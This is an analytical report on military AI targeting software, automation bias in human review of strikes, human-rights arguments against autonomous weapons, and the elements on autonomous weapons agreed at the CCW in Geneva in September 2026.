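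A database error does not legally excuse a commander. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that American planners failed to take all feasible precautions. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Washington rejected the report, which is not legally binding. If the mission is right about the point of impact, a more accurate weapon would still have hit the school.

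### How much human approval can catch

Automation bias takes two forms. People miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, or they follow a machine's wrong advice despite having better information in front of them. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, whereas students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same problems. When the aid recommended a step that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

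Targeting officers have more training than students in a laboratory, and much more at stake. But the students could consult reliable gauges, and an officer has no such check if the only other evidence is the database that caused the software's error.

Suppose that software marks 1,000 people as targets and that 10 per cent of the marks, or 100, are wrong. At 20 seconds a case, one reviewer would finish the list in about five and a half hours, and would have only those 20 seconds to judge whether each mark was wrong. Checking only that each target is male would catch the women on the list but miss every man wrongly marked. If 10 of the 100 errors were women, 90 errors would remain. If reviewers instead deferred to the software as often as the students followed bad advice, about 65 would remain.

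Experience would not necessarily make the reviewer more suspicious either. Somebody who approved all 1,000 names unread would be right nine times out of ten, and after a bombing it may be hard to learn that the dead man was not a militant. Checking each name for half an hour would give a better chance of finding the errors, but it would take 500 hours, or 50 reviewers working a ten-hour day. An army could assign that many reviewers, but it would lose much of the speed for which it bought the software. Joseph Chapa, an ethicist quoted in the Newsweek analysis, also says that the tools exist to speed decisions up, while verifying their output slows decisions down.

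Review can work when people have time and separate evidence. Earlier in 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, written with the help of AI, wrongly indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. CNN's account, relayed in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), rests on four anonymous sources. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst who prepared the report missed the error, and later reviewers found it before anybody boarded. There were no common rules for catching AI mistakes, so the discovery depended on how those reviewers worked.

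Human approval is therefore a real safeguard only if the reviewer has enough time, evidence that does not come from the software or its sources, and the authority to refuse without having to justify the delay. By the officers' account, reviewers in the first weeks in Gaza had at most that authority. At Minab, a reviewer who compared the target with the same outdated record would have confirmed the mistake, however long they took. Brianna Rosen, a former adviser to the US National Security Council whom Newsweek also interviewed, adds that software influences a decision before the official sees it, by determining which information and options appear.

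### The case that software reduces harm

Supporters reply that people without such software also make terrible mistakes, often because they cannot find what their own side already knows. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by an executive at the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software takes over the collecting, analysts have more time for judgement. The software can also show commanders the locations of civilians and the target on the same map.

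Minab illustrates this argument, since a system that had linked the 2019 note to the target record might have saved the school. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, another of Newsweek's experts, wants militaries to build in tools designed specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Software could, for instance, search public records for schools and hospitals near each target and hold back any strike for which the imagery is too old. It would not tire or slow down as the number of targets grew.

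So far the published evidence is mostly about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making it less rigorous, but does not compare civilian deaths with and without the system. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. CSIS says Maven has improved a good deal since then, so these numbers are probably out of date.

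Commanders can use the time that targeting software saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets, and the first day of strikes in Iran suggests that they did a lot of the latter. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI's role in those strikes have drawn attention away from how far militaries are giving up deliberation for speed. More people could also die even if the error rate falls. If software halved the share of wrong targets while the number of strikes rose tenfold, there would be five times as many wrong strikes.

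### Why the Geneva talks leave this software out

Neither Lavender nor Maven counts as an autonomous weapon in the Geneva talks, because a person approves the targets they propose, however brief the approval. Even Stop Killer Robots separates such software from autonomous weapons in its August 2026 paper for governments, which names Ukraine as a place where autonomous weapons are in use and puts Gaza and Iran under "military AI more broadly".

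Under the Geneva definition, a loitering munition that looks for radars over empty desert is an autonomous weapon, even if its commander spent a day studying the area. The definition excludes a program that lists thousands of people for bombing, even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on each name, although the program is plainly more dangerous to civilians. The law of armed conflict applies to both, but any new treaty built on the Geneva definition would cover only the munition.

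The exclusion has practical reasons. Armies have long used maps, card files and databases to choose targets, and negotiators would struggle to define when a database becomes a system that needs its own treaty. Adding software that major powers already rely on would also give them another reason to block an agreement. But governments could regulate how strikes are approved instead of regulating the software. They could require whoever approves a strike to have seen evidence from outside the software, and require the military to record what that person checked and for how long. Such a rule would work for both Maven and drones. Without one, a government could keep a largely automated targeting process outside an autonomous weapons treaty by having an officer click to approve each strike.

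## The human rights case against autonomous weapons

In Gaza and Iran, officers approved the strikes that software proposed, however briefly they reviewed them. With an autonomous weapon, nobody approves the individual strike. Campaigners argue that killing people this way violates their rights, even if the strike complies with the law of armed conflict.

The fullest version of the argument is Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which Bonnie Docherty wrote for the organisation and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It covers four rights (to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy) and two principles (human dignity and non-discrimination). The paper is thorough, but it is advocacy, since Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots and wants a treaty.

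Most of the harms Docherty describes are predictions. Her evidence comes mainly from related technologies, such as face recognition and targeting software, because there are hardly any documented attacks on people by autonomous weapons. Some of her predictions depend on the limits of current software and could prove wrong as it improves, but others, especially the one about dignity, would hold however good the machines became.

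### Judging that force is a last resort

Human rights law forbids governments from killing arbitrarily. UN standards from 1979 and 1990 set out the tests of necessity, proportionality and last resort that police officers must meet. Firing a gun is usually necessary only if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and it is a last resort only if persuasion and milder means have failed or would clearly fail.

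Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would struggle with each test. An officer reads the face and voice of a man with a knife to judge whether he is about to attack, and can try to talk him down. Someone confronted by an armed robot may not know how to behave, and the software could mistake visible fear for aggression.

Because real threats are rare, even accurate software can flag more harmless people than attackers. Suppose a police robot meets 10,000 people holding something that could be a weapon, and ten of them are about to attack. If its software recognises 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about ten attackers and 100 harmless people. An officer faces the same odds but can ask a question or step back to gather more evidence before shooting.

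A robot might also be able to gather evidence, and it could wait longer before firing. The 1990 standards let officers fire in self-defence, but a robot has no life of its own to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire until an attack on somebody else had clearly begun. Docherty's claim that there was little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff also looks weaker than it did in April 2025, now that language models converse fluently. But fluency is weak evidence that a model could calm an armed and terrified person. A robot that can safely absorb an attack also has less need of a gun, except to protect bystanders.

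The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, left some room for this reply. In 2019 it said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they had established that using them would respect the right to life.

The right to life still applies in war, but the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. A soldier need not try persuasion first, so in one respect the machine's task is easier. But it must still recognise people whom the law protects, and surrender is especially difficult to recognise. The ICRC points out that there is no agreed way to express it. France and Belgium read a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or stagger towards the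 enemy for help. The ICRC adds that releasing swarms of weapons that cannot recognise such people could amount to denying quarter, or fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The law forbids denying quarter even to combatants.

### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than people do, because soldiers get so many of these difficult judgements wrong. A robot would not shoot out of fear, rage or revenge. It could hold fire when the target was uncertain, since it would not have to protect itself, and it could report unlawful conduct by the soldiers around it. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended shot against rules drawn from the law and the mission's orders, and block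 any shot that broke them.

He compared robots with troops as they actually behave. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect.

Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack compassion, which sometimes restrains people more than the law requires. Docherty supports this by quoting Dave Grossman, a retired US Army Ranger, who says that most men have an intense resistance to killing. Grossman relied heavily on the military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who said that no more than a quarter of American riflemen fired their weapons in Second World War battles. Historians have found no sign that Marshall collected the data to support this. Compassion saves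 some people, but nobody knows how many, or whether they outnumber the victims of fear and rage.

A rule in the ethical governor against shooting soldiers who surrender does not protect them if the camera software has already labelled them as attackers.

Researchers could test Arkin's claim by putting soldiers and machines through the same staged encounters, with surrenders, wounded fighters, children holding toy guns and enemies dressed as civilians. Military lawyers would then judge every shot and every decision to hold fire, without knowing which came from machines. The trial would have to be large, because even if a system fired no unlawful shots in 3,000 independent encounters, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it would fire unlawfully in fewer than about one in 1,000. That result would apply only to conditions like those in the trial, and an enemy who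 learned which cues the software used would soon change them. Arkin himself has backed a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets the required standard.

### Dignity when fewer people die

If such trials succeeded, an army might be able to show that an autonomous weapon killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten. Human Rights Watch would still object, because it believes dignity depends on how a decision to kill is made as well as on the result. It argues that each person has irreplaceable worth, so whoever kills must be able to understand what is being lost. A machine cannot understand this because it is not alive, and its designers have already reduced the victim to a pattern of data. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought this argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, writing that a human being somewhere must decide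 to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost.

The argument has some support in law. The CCW bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though soldiers may lawfully kill the same people, so states sometimes outlaw a weapon for reasons other than how many people it kills. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects, even to save more people on the ground. But it found no violation of dignity if everyone aboard was an attacker, so the ruling helps campaigners less when the targets are enemy fighters.

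Critics reply that modern war already involves very little of the reflection that Heyns wanted to protect. An artillery crew firing at a map reference does not know whom its shells will hit. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher has argued that autonomous weapons threaten their victims' dignity no more than other weapons do. A person also deliberates before activating an autonomous weapon, though without knowing exactly whom it will kill.

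The harder problem is that the five civilians whom the machine would have spared have dignity too. Their families could fairly ask why their relatives had to die so that a human could make the decision. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist whom Docherty quotes on robots' inability to empathise, warned in a 2019 article against relying on dignity alone. Dignity seems a good reason to prefer a human decision when the expected harm is about the same, but it is a much weaker reason to accept more deaths. Governments do not face that choice until somebody shows that autonomous weapons would reduce deaths.

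### Bias and the data behind it

Docherty's evidence is strongest on discrimination, because researchers have measured it in related software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had three commercial programs classify photographs of parliamentarians as male or female. Each program misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of light-skinned men. One misclassified over 20 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the other two misclassified over 34 per cent.

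In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, recognising a particular person. Many wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others, with high rates among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests training data was part of the cause. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

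Developers can reduce bias. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three original programs in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 per cent in the worst of the three and below 2 per cent in the best. All these figures are old and are a poor guide to current software, but they show that a low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group.

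How much the problem affects a weapon depends on what the weapon is designed to detect. A munition that identifies tanks by heat and shape does not use faces, but a drone that compares faces with a list of wanted men could have the same problem, and a false match could kill somebody. For a camera high above a battlefield, skin colour may matter less than clothing, posture and what a person is carrying. Human Rights Watch warns that software trained on military records, in which most fighters are men, might learn to treat male civilians as combatants.

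The same detection flaw can also have opposite effects in different weapons. Xinyue Li and colleagues found in 2023 that pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars missed children much more often than adults. That flaw might spare children if a weapon searches for people, but it could get them killed if the weapon searches for vehicles and holds fire when it detects bystanders.

People with disabilities face further risks. Software could mistake a cane for a gun, or an unusual gait for a threat. Docherty describes a test of a model that a weapon could use. The model would have applied force to somebody moving backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would go forwards. With more training data, it made the same error with greater confidence.

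Soldiers and police officers are biased too, and engineers can at least measure a program's error rates before anyone uses it. Docherty answers that people can learn to check their prejudices and can be punished for acting on them. Both points are fair, and bias is a strong argument for testing weapons on every group they might encounter. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because the bias might shrink.

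Making the software more accurate for the people it misreads may require more data about them, which raises privacy concerns. Governments may interfere with privacy only if this is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. Docherty expects weapons that recognise people to depend on mass surveillance, including face scans, phone locations and private messages, and argues that such blanket collection would be neither necessary nor proportionate. People could not withdraw their consent afterwards, because the model would already have been trained on their data. For similar reasons, Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls for any treaty to include privacy safeguards.

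This surveillance already exists, since decision-support software such as Lavender uses personal data. But a weapon that homes in on radar signals needs no personal data, so the privacy argument applies only to some autonomous weapons. Docherty doubts that developing these weapons is a legitimate aim partly because they would violate the rights to life, assembly and remedy, so readers who reject those claims have less reason to accept the privacy argument.

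### Who answers for a wrongful death

The right to a remedy obliges states to investigate serious violations, prosecute the people responsible and compensate the victims. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He held that fighting justly requires that somebody can fairly be blamed for deaths in war, and he imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Blaming the programmer would be unfair if the programmer had warned that the system would sometimes behave unpredictably. Blaming the commander would be unfair because the commander did not choose the target and could not have foreseen the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, and compared them to child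 soldiers, who act for themselves without being fully responsible for what they do.

Human Rights Watch argues that it could be hard to hold anyone legally responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons. Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But the operator of an opaque system may be unable to foresee what it will do, and cannot punish it. Suing the manufacturer would often fail too. In the United States, a contractor can escape liability if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Another exception covers harm from combat.

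The Indian outlet ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States are among the governments that consider existing law sufficient. That law places duties on states and individuals, and those duties still apply when a weapon is autonomous. The draft under negotiation that month also stated that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed this point in *Box V* (2026).

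Command responsibility may be the wrong doctrine, because a munition is not a subordinate. If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC argues, a commander breaks the law by launching a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. Under Additional Protocol I, the state is also responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

This answers most of Sparrow's argument, but a smaller gap remains. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and international courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough. If a weapon that has passed its tests hits the wrong target once in every 1,000 uses, each commander who launches one may have acted reasonably. But an army that launches 10,000 should expect about ten strikes on the wrong target, and the officials who approved the weapon knew this. Criminal law is bad at assigning blame for a predictable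 number of accidents when each was unlikely. Governments could narrow the gap by making a named official responsible for approving each weapon, and by compensating victims without requiring them to prove fault.

Victims of strikes ordered by people often have no remedy either. In *HRC 62*, his annual report to the UN Human Rights Council, Türk (2026) again urged publication of the American findings on the school in Minab. A state that does not want to investigate itself already has many excuses, and autonomy would add another.

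### Police, protests and borders

Human rights law matters most outside war, because the law of armed conflict does not govern ordinary policing or border control. Under a 2001 amendment, the CCW does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances either. A new CCW protocol could have a wider scope, but diplomats in Geneva have concentrated on war. Human Rights Watch (2025) prefers the UN General Assembly as a forum, partly because it allows a fuller discussion of human rights.

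A treaty limited to armed conflict could leave police free to use weapons that it bans in war. This has happened with tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a method of warfare but permits for law enforcement.

Autonomous weapons would be especially harmful at protests. People keep their right to peaceful assembly even when there is some pushing and shoving or a few people around them are violent. Protesters may carry gas masks, helmets or mock weapons to make a point, so software that judged people by what they held or how they moved could easily pick out the wrong ones. Human Rights Watch also predicts that the threat of armed machines would deter people from protesting. The evidence for this is indirect. Police already use drones to record and profile protesters in places such as France and Hong Kong, but those drones do not choose people to shoot.

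In 2020 the Human Rights Committee said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against people at an assembly. This position was firmer than its statement on the right to life, which was conditional. Supporters of military autonomy could accept the assembly rule without giving up any battlefield use they want. The argument for the rule is therefore persuasive, but it supports a ban on police use more than a ban in war.

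In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive delivered by a remotely operated robot. Letting such a machine choose its target would be a much bigger step. Amnesty International's *AI Submission to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) argues that policing compatible with human rights depends on trust and direct engagement with the public, which an armed machine could hardly provide.

At borders, the people in danger would often be migrants and refugees, who may have little chance of bringing a case against the state that shot at them. E. Tendayi Achiume, then UN special rapporteur on racism, warned in 2020 that autonomous weapons could affect these groups disproportionately. In 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, who held Heyns's former post, asked states to pledge not to use autonomous weapons domestically, which any government could do without waiting for a treaty.

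### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

Both the UN human rights office and the Red Cross want states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In November 2026 Volker Türk, who heads the UN office, also called for a ban on systems that humans cannot fully understand, predict, explain or control, according to Anews' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026). He opposes autonomous weapons in policing, even "less-lethal" ones, because a machine cannot assess whether force is necessary or whether milder means would work. Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes him as saying that the right to life obliges states to limit the spread of potentially lethal weapons, and that the most effective way to do this would be to ban those that target people.

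The ICRC starts from the law of armed conflict. In August 2026 it proposed a clause prohibiting any autonomous weapon that would be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The text agreed in September contains no such clause. The ICRC fears that police would use these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. It also argues that a ban would be most effective now, while armies use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. That month the heads of the UN and the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans.

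A total ban would rule out some uses that pose little danger to civilians. An autonomous gun covering a fenced strip that civilians cannot enter, for example, could save the lives of the guards it replaced. But a soldier who walked up to the fence to surrender would depend entirely on the software to recognise that he was surrendering.

The line between targeting people and targeting objects is not clear-cut, because a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews. If letting machines decide who lives violates human dignity, tank crews should be protected too, yet the ICRC's clause would not protect them. Human Rights Watch could answer that targeting a tank by its profile does not reduce a person to data, but the crew would die with no more human deliberation than an infantryman targeted by a machine. The legal reason for the line is stronger, because a soldier's status can change much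 faster than a tank's. The 1997 mine ban treaty draws a similar line, prohibiting mines that a footstep sets off but not those built for vehicles.

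## The text on autonomous weapons agreed in September 2026

The text that governments agreed in Geneva on 4 September 2026 is the most detailed one on autonomous weapons that all 128 parties to the CCW, including Russia, the United States and China, have accepted. It sets out "elements" for a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature", so governments agreed on what the rules might contain but left open whether they would be binding. The text does not include the proposed ban on weapons that target people.

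The elements are in the expert group's final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Much of the evidence for how the wording changed and what survived comes from earlier drafts, statements that delegations and campaigners made afterwards, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of transcripts. Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, and they are not official records.

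### From eleven principles to a draft

In 2019 the CCW's parties endorsed eleven short guiding principles. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review new weapons and protect them from hackers and terrorists. Another principle is that no measure should hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomy. The principles did not describe what an autonomous weapon is or prohibit any. In 2023 the expert group added that states should, when necessary, limit the targets of these weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operations.

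The group's next chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks, over three years and 30 days of formal meetings. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is a useful baseline because the final year of bargaining started from it. In den Bosch revised it in June 2026, turned it into a draft final report in July, circulated further suggestions in August and redrafted it again on 3 September, with a day and a half left.

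In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, known as the rolling text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) praises the text for following the two-tier approach.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the elements apply to. The December version described them as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could still meet this description even if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if an army could use it without killing anybody.

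Diplomats argued for two years about the word "identify". The chair dropped it in May 2025 and restored it that December, as Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The wording mattered because if a weapon has to perform all three functions to count as autonomous, a government could give one of them to a soldier and claim that the weapon was not autonomous. The soldier might confirm that the shapes on a screen were vehicles and leave the machine to decide which vehicle to hit.

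Sari thinks the list of verbs is a mistake in any case, because people and machines both take part in identifying and selecting targets. Engineers write the target profile and decide how close a match must be, long before the weapon compares anything with it. He recommended returning to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. The group kept all three verbs, so the loophole depends on how strictly governments read them.

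On the final evening, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had worked. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" applied to the whole description, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function mattered. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them. Ireland had warned during the week that wording based on design would open a loophole, and it was right, since a manufacturer can declare any purpose it likes. On the chair's reading, a piloted drone with a dormant target-seeking mode counts as an autonomous weapon, and a software update could turn an ordinary drone into one.

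Delegates also disagreed about the word "lethal", which the group inherited with its mandate. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the description. Panama replied that the term has no basis in IHL, which protects civilians from injury as well as death and also protects their property. Delegates compromised by leaving "lethal" in the name and keeping the December provision on uses that kill nobody, so a drone that only destroys empty vehicles can still count as a lethal autonomous weapon.

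### A radar search and a chosen formation

By June 2026, paragraph 25 included an exclusion for attacks in which people have already determined the specific target or group of targets. This was meant to keep ordinary fire-and-forget missiles out of the description. In den Bosch later changed "group of targets" to "specific group of targets". The scope of the exclusion is the least certain part of the paragraph.

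A loitering munition sent over hostile territory to attack any air-defence radar it detects is clearly an autonomous weapon under the chair's understanding, because the commander chooses only the class of target and the munition itself determines which objects within that class to attack.

Now suppose she has satellite photographs of one air-defence battery, with four radars parked in a wood, and sends the same munition to attack that battery. The chair defined a specific group as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, and gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. On that reading, her attack falls outside the description, although the munition still selects which of the four radars to hit.

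The munition recognises a type of radar and probably cannot tell one battery from another. If the battery drives away and another arrives, or if a civilian radar with a similar signal starts up nearby, the software will behave as it would have on the first mission. The two missions differ only in what the commander knows, and that knowledge goes out of date. In the debate recorded by the United Nations, Ireland, following Brazil and Pakistan, said that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels.

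Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh, Colombia and the ICRC wanted to reorder the words to "group of specific targets", which would have required a person to pick each radar. In den Bosch kept his own wording, and the understanding he read out contains no time limit. A sensible reading would apply the exclusion if the munition arrives ten minutes after the last photograph and refuse it after six hours, but a government could defend a looser reading.

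The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the capability test. The munition can choose among unfamiliar radars on both missions, so if capability is the only test, it should count as autonomous on both. Russia could use the exclusion to argue that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was not autonomous, because an operator had chosen the petrol station. IHL would still apply to the attack, but the additional safeguards in the elements might not.

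### Prohibitions on what was already unlawful

On the law, the December draft first stated that international humanitarian law governs every weapon, past, present or future, and imposes duties on states, parties to conflicts and individuals rather than on machines. It also repeated the Martens clause, then set out three prohibitions on use.

- States may not use autonomous weapons that inherently cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason.
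- They may not use one whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.
- They may not direct one at civilians or civilian objects.

All of this was already law. The second prohibition comes closest to being new, because it specifically covers the danger of software behaving unexpectedly. But even the ICRC, which pressed governments to keep it, says it reflects the existing rules against indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

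The text therefore keeps the two-tier approach mainly in structure. Some paragraphs prohibit weapons and others regulate them, so France was formally right to say after the adoption that the text confirmed the approach. But the prohibitions cover only weapons that no army could lawfully use anyway. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in its 2026 yearbook that governments still disagreed about which autonomous weapons to prohibit and which to restrict, and the September text does not settle that disagreement.

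The ICRC proposed two additions that would have given the structure more content. One was a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that target people, with the words "presence, proximity or contact" taken from the 1997 mine ban treaty. Neither the agreed text nor the December and July drafts contained this ban.

The other addition would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The December draft included a similar measure, which the ICRC treats as an earlier version of its own rule. It restricted the weapons' use to "military objects" inside a defined perimeter, but was no longer in the text by July. The ICRC asked in August, and again during the session, for it to be restored. Neither the chair's summary of the adopted text nor Human Rights Watch's mentions its return.

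The ICRC's rule was probably the most useful protection for civilians that the negotiators dropped. A petrol station becomes a military objective only through its location, purpose or use, so under the rule no autonomous drone could have searched for targets there, however good its software. Armies have reason to resist the rule because it would also stop autonomous weapons from attacking trucks full of ammunition, which are lawful targets.

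### What changed after December

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the weapon | Can identify, select and engage | Same three verbs, with an exclusion for specific targets that people have determined |
| Law to comply with | International law, "in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States to refrain if the weapon cannot comply with IHL | Deleted on 3 September |
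| Kind of target | "Military objects" | Restriction gone by July |
| Weapons that target people | No ban | No ban |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| System altering its own mission | No significant change without a human | On France's list of missing elements |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted |

The largest single loss was the removal of the paragraph on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception much like one in the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions.

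In den Bosch explained the deletion on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, but changing it to "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted this.

His reasoning was respectable, but it is odd that the elements cover the use of an unlawful weapon and not its manufacture or its sale by governments. Article 36 reviews fill part of the gap for the states that conduct them. The CCW has gone further in the past, with a 1995 protocol that bans both the use and the transfer of blinding lasers. Armed groups may eventually buy autonomous weapons, so a rule on transfer would matter at least as much as a rule on use.

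The change to the applicable law looks smaller. Panama and Bangladesh wanted the elements to refer to international law in general, because human rights law and the law of state responsibility can also apply to an attack. Israel wanted a reference to IHL alone. The United States proposed a formula close to one in the CCW's preamble, and when in den Bosch presented the adopted report, he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes this as narrowing the scope to IHL. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since human rights law still applies in war, but the formula would not cover police who used an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

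### Control and human judgement

Panama called the paragraphs on the human role the heart of the discussion. In the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons complied with international law. In August the chair suggested reversing the order to "control and human judgement" and putting context in a separate paragraph.

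Israel welcomed the reversal because, according to the United Nations transcript, putting "human" in front of both nouns could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. It said that people could exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it, without supervising every stage. The United Kingdom added that human supervision was only one kind of control, alongside the limits an armed force builds into its weapons and procedures. Portugal objected that control must be human by nature. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the paragraph specified that humans exercise the control.

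Ireland proposed that people should "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore answered that this would be impossible in air defence and would contradict the idea of autonomy.

The ICRC took a position between these two that seems the most workable. In its view, IHL requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A munition that nobody can recall might meet this standard over an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes, but fail it over a town. The standard could also accommodate drones that lose their radio link to jamming, which a duty of constant supervision could not.

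The text's weakness is that so many things can count as control. Italy later described the agreed version as saying that people exercise control "directly or indirectly". Canada understood this to include steps taken before an attack as well as during it. Bangladesh feared that human involvement could become merely "remote or procedural". If designing the software counts, a government could claim that an engineer who finished work two years before a strike had exercised control over it.

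The December draft had several concrete measures to prevent that. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements. They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without a human, for example through machine learning in flight.

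Delegations disagreed about the status of these measures. The ICRC called them a minimum that every autonomous weapon had to meet, and pointed out that they set no numerical thresholds, such as a maximum area or flight time. Canada said they were neither existing obligations nor a list that states had to follow in full. By the last week, the draft no longer included the limit on the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it restored.

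The chair said the adopted text contains measures on control. A week later, Panama complained that the text lacked guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. Both could be right if some measures were kept in less detailed form.

### Testing, review and accountability

The December draft covered the weapon's whole life cycle. Under the draft, states should conduct legal reviews before deployment and review later modifications that significantly affected how the weapon found and attacked targets. They should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train the people who would use it. They should also take steps against biased data and automation bias.

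The testing provisions weakened during the negotiations. The June and July 2026 drafts required the functions that find and attack targets to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four words that were not in the December draft. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept them with some clarification because they held "great importance" for many delegations, although others objected that IHL gave the terms no agreed meaning. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains none of the four.

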